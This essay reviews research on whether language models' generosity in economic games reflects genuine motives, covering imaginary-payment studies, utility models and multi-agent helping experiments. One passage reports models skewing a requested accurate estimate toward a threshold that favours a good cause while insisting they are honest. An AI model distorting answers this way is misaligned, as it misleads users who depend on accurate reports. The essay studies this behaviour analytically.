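A chatbot that gives away half of $100 in a dictator game loses nothing, because nobody pays it and it has no use for money. This is the simplest argument against treating such gifts as altruism. An altruist gives something up so that someone else will benefit, and a choice made with nothing to lose cannot show that the chooser would do that. Models do change their offers when the stated sum grows, but the larger sum is still imaginary, so they still have nothing to lose.

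If giving money away is not a sacrifice for a model, then a model that keeps everything is not being greedy. The same argument makes the gifts poor evidence of altruism, but it does not show that models lack concern for others, since a person can want someone else to do well without giving anything up.

### People also play for imaginary money

Psychologists often ask people to divide money that nobody will receive, and they still learn something from the answers, though how much depends on the game. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, a 2012 study by Amir and colleagues, 756 people played online, some for imaginary money and some for $1. Dictators gave 43.8% of the imaginary money but 33.2% of the real dollar. Ultimatum offers rose slightly with payment, from 46.1% to 49.7%. Payment did not significantly change minimum acceptable offers or either player's transfers in the trust game. Unpaid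 answers are therefore least reliable in the dictator game, which also supplies much of the evidence that models are generous.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2026), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, had 1,195 people in Britain divide £1. Some knew they would be paid, some had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and some played for nothing. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave. When the researchers repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people, those certain of payment became more selfish. *Imagine being a nice guy*, a paper on imaginary and real payment, describes similarly mixed results from earlier studies. In one, dictators with real money were slightly more generous, though not significantly so.

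These comparisons may understate the effect of payment, because many unpaid players expect money anyway. In a further test with 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that only about 30% of those told the payment was "hypothetical" understood that they would get nothing. The amount people gave was also more closely related to their beliefs about payment than to the instructions.

Unpaid people also resembled the models in one respect, as their choices clustered more tightly around an equal split than those of paid people. Fehr and Schmidt's formula suggests why. Suppose that an imaginary dollar of one's own counts for only a fraction c of a real one, while an unequal split looks just as bad on paper as in life. A dictator who gives g dollars out of 10, up to half, then has a utility of

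U = c(10 − g) − β(10 − 2g)

Each extra dollar given changes the dictator's utility by 2β − c, where β is guilt and c is the weight the dictator puts on their own money, so the dictator gives half whenever β is above c/2. With real money, c is 1 and β must be above 0.5. If c is 0.2, a β just above 0.1 is enough, and if c is zero, any β above zero produces an equal split. A model that always gives half of an imaginary sum might therefore have a much lower β than the usual calculation implies.

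Researchers can judge how far to trust people's unpaid answers by paying similar people and seeing what changes. They cannot run an equivalent test on a model unless they find something that matters to it, or at least to the task it is doing.

Another reply is that a model's generosity can matter even if the model sacrifices nothing. A model that negotiates for someone or manages their budget gives away that person's money, and the loss is real whether or not the model minds it. In practice, then, what matters is what the model reliably does in such situations. This is a good reason to study the games, but it changes the question from why a model gives to what it will do. It also assumes that choices about imaginary dollars carry over to other settings.

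### A summary of choices, or something that guides them?

Whether it matters that a model gives up nothing by being generous depends on what a preference is. On one view, a preference is only a summary of choices. Saying that a player has a β of 0.6 means that their choices look like those of someone with that much guilt. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Seror in similar terms, saying that models made moral choices "as if guided by an underlying utility function". A model can have preferences in this sense without being paid or wanting anything. The summary must still predict choices that weren't used to make it, because otherwise it only lists past answers.

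Abels and colleagues put that requirement to the test. They summarised each model's choices with the same formula twice, once from 15 sets of isolated choices and once from games with a partner. In simplified notation, the formula is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here X is the model's payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e apply to money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. The researchers point out that a model's choices may fit the formula even if nothing inside the model calculates these values.

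In the isolated choices, *a* was about 0.5 for all three models, so they valued the partner's money about as much as their own. This matches the equal weights that Mei and colleagues found for GPT-4. But in all three games, *a* was close to zero. If inequality and the environment play no part, a player with an *a* of 0.5 gives up $1 whenever the partner gains more than $1. With an *a* of 0.05, the player does so only if the partner gains more than $19.

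The contrast was clearest in the common fund game, where contributing costs a player money but raises the players' combined payoff. A player who weighted both payoffs equally would contribute everything, and one who cared only about their own would contribute nothing. Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B earned a lot for themselves and left their partners with little. Gemma 4 31B did the same to a lesser extent.

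Inequality had a weight near zero in both sets of estimates, but the environment mattered much less in the games. Trouble with planning ahead cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The partner may have mattered more. The prompt in the games disclosed the fixed rule that the partner followed, so a model might have treated the partner as a program with no welfare to consider. Each game also had only one wording.

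The models could act on concern for the partner when a prompt told them to. In the games, personas meant to ignore the partner's money had an average a of 0.05, and those meant to care only about the partner's money averaged 0.93. The figures for the isolated choices were similar, at 0.01 and 0.96. The gap between isolated choices and games therefore appears mostly when the models have no such instructions. The estimates, which summarize the models' choices as if they came from stable preferences, carried over better from one game to another than from isolated choices to games.

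On a more demanding view, a preference is a motive, so it has to guide action as well as describe it. A woman who wants a stranger to have $5 might hand over the money, but she might also walk further, work longer or take more care to get it to them. If her wish affected only her answers to questions about dividing money, we would doubt that she had it. Researchers can test for such a motive even when they cannot pay the model, by finding out which outcomes it seems to prefer and then checking whether it does better work when that would bring them about.

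### Do models write better for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first had each model choose repeatedly between two outcomes of the same type, such as saving 60 giant pandas or some number of another species, or saving 1,000 people from one country or some people from another. Other choices were between people of different religions or between political policies. From these choices they gave every outcome a score, so that a larger difference in scores meant a more predictable choice. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome, so on the "as if" view these models had preferences.

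The models then wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts for each pair of entries differed only in the promised outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcomes, compared the entries in each of the 8,400 pairs in both orders and decided by majority vote.

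Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice the difference. The table shows how often the first entry in each comparison won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make a great effort against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
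| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to any model's work on any task. The interval allows for a small average advantage, but one of more than about four percentage points is unlikely. A larger gap between the two outcomes' scores did not help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. Urging the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Their entries became longer and used a more varied vocabulary, and a separate model rated the essays' arguments as deeper.

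The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, such as funding for bioweapons research, even after the researchers removed refusals. The drop was largest in the grant summaries, where those written for harmful outcomes won only 29.9% of comparisons. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid such outcomes. The models did not write any better for outcomes that they ranked highly.

The null result has several possible explanations besides a lack of motive. The promise that an essay competition will save pandas is implausible, and a model that doubts it has no reason to work for it. The researchers answer that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This shows that the models took the outcomes into account, but perhaps not that they believed the outcomes were real. A model trained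 to keep away from bioweapons might write a worse proposal even if it thought the scenario was a test.

The models might also have been writing as well as they could. To check this, Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for preferred outcomes with entries from the ordinary prompt in the effort test. The entries for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. Urging more effort had easily improved on that same prompt, so the models were not simply at their limit. Because the ordinary prompt already promised to fund care at a children's hospital, this comparison alone cannot show that a good outcome has no effect, but the comparison with no stated outcome tests that directly.

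A harder problem is that, without a human comparison, nobody knows whether people would write measurably better essays for a cause they prefer under the same conditions. A conscientious translator might do equally careful work for every client and still prefer some of them. The researchers did not have the budget for human participants and think their conclusion about models holds regardless. It does hold as a description of what the models did, but if people also showed no difference, the test could not distinguish a creature with desires from one without them.

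The outcomes in the experiment were lives and policies, not another player's payoff, so it also does not show how the models would behave in a game about money. It does show that consistent choices are not enough to infer a motive, and the evidence for generosity in models consists mostly of choices. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models and accept that those might behave differently.

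### Evidence that preferences affect effort

Other experiments have found that what models say they like does match what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. When the models later had to choose between two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated modestly (0.33 to 0.41) with the quality of the finished work. The researchers conclude that models behave as if they have motivation.

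This is weaker evidence of a motive than it may seem. In the choice experiment, the researchers stopped the model once it had picked a task, so it never had to do the task. The ratings may also be predictions of how well the model will do. If so, a model that rates coding highly and counting to a billion poorly will naturally do better at coding. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

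When Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same, their results looked more like Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' reported motivation, but encouragement like this improved only some models' work. Discouraging prompts reliably made the work worse. One of them told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to telling it to do badly.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Value Leakage*, a study of how models' values affect answers that should be neutral. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that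 benefited the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and revised its figure step by step to 36 million, just under the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

Here the models gave up some of the accuracy the task required for an outcome that would benefit others. That is closer to a sacrifice than any gift in a dictator game. Preferred outcomes may have had no effect on the writing tasks because a better essay only improves the chance of winning, while a number on the right side of the threshold determines where the donation goes. Still, the models may have been trying to please the user, who presumably wanted the good cause to win. One example of a Qwen model's reasoning included this consideration.

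In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts each model made before giving up. Models made more attempts for recipients they had separately said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The recipients ranged from charities to a coffee fund and the Chinese Communist Party, so the pattern could reflect reluctance to help some recipients as much as eagerness to help others. Claude and Gemini made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient, more than when the researchers assigned them one of the same recipients.

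Both experiments used stronger models than most of Zhou and Ackerman's, and both measured something simpler than the quality of writing. They are good evidence that models' preferences sometimes affect what they do. But the models that persisted had no other work to do, so they lost little by making extra attempts.

### When helping takes something the task needs

An AI agent that works over many steps has scarce resources, such as a limited number of turns. Researchers can therefore make helping a sacrifice without paying anyone, by letting an agent use those resources on another agent's task.

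*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models help each other when helping requires no sacrifice. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. An agent gave up nothing by sending a piece and kept a copy, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the possible output, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, and o3 only 17%.

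The researchers then tested separately whether the models could obtain and use information and whether they would share it. When a program answered every request automatically, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini completed more than 90% of the possible tasks, so they knew how to ask for information and use it. When a program made the requests and the models had to answer them, the same three completed less than 20%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The case is less clear for o3-mini, which had answered about 95% of requests when the agents made their own. It may have coped badly with the much larger number of automatic requests. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that withheld information.

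GPT-5 mini was also the stingiest proposer in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment, and o3-mini almost never shared in the games that Lu and colleagues ran. The match is only suggestive, but a motive should produce this kind of consistency across tasks, in this case a consistent lack of generosity. These models also withheld information when sharing it would have lost them nothing, which weakens the argument that models give because they have nothing to lose.

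In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) made helping compete with the helper's own work. Two agents running GPT-6 Luna had separate tasks and no shared reward, and one of them could make a change that the other needed. With 15 turns per task, the helper made the change in 86% of tasks without any instruction to help. With eight turns it did so in 43% of tasks, and with four it did so in none, while still completing 98% of its own tasks.

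The agents could still help. When Choudhury and colleagues told them to help if they could, again with only four turns, they did so in 87% of tasks. Only the help that the researchers had not told them to give disappeared, whether or not the other agent had asked for it. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's willingness to help without instructions depends on how little it has to give up, though it comes from one model in one kind of task. People may also stop doing favours when they are busy, and few would call their earlier favours insincere.

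Another difficulty is that losses of this kind fall mainly on the user who set the task. An agent that protects its own work may be acting out of loyalty to that user, while one that abandons the work to help a stranger is being generous with the user's time. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling the agent that the user leaves the decision to it.

Two agents could play a dictator game with turns instead of dollars. Suppose one agent has ten turns and needs six to finish its task, while the other has none and needs four. Giving four lets both finish. An agent that gives half out of habit would hand over five and fail at its own task, even though the other needed only four. If the other agent needs seven turns instead, only one of them can finish, and an equal split means neither does. An agent that gave seven would be giving up its own task for the other's, and a game with imaginary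 money can't test whether it would do that.
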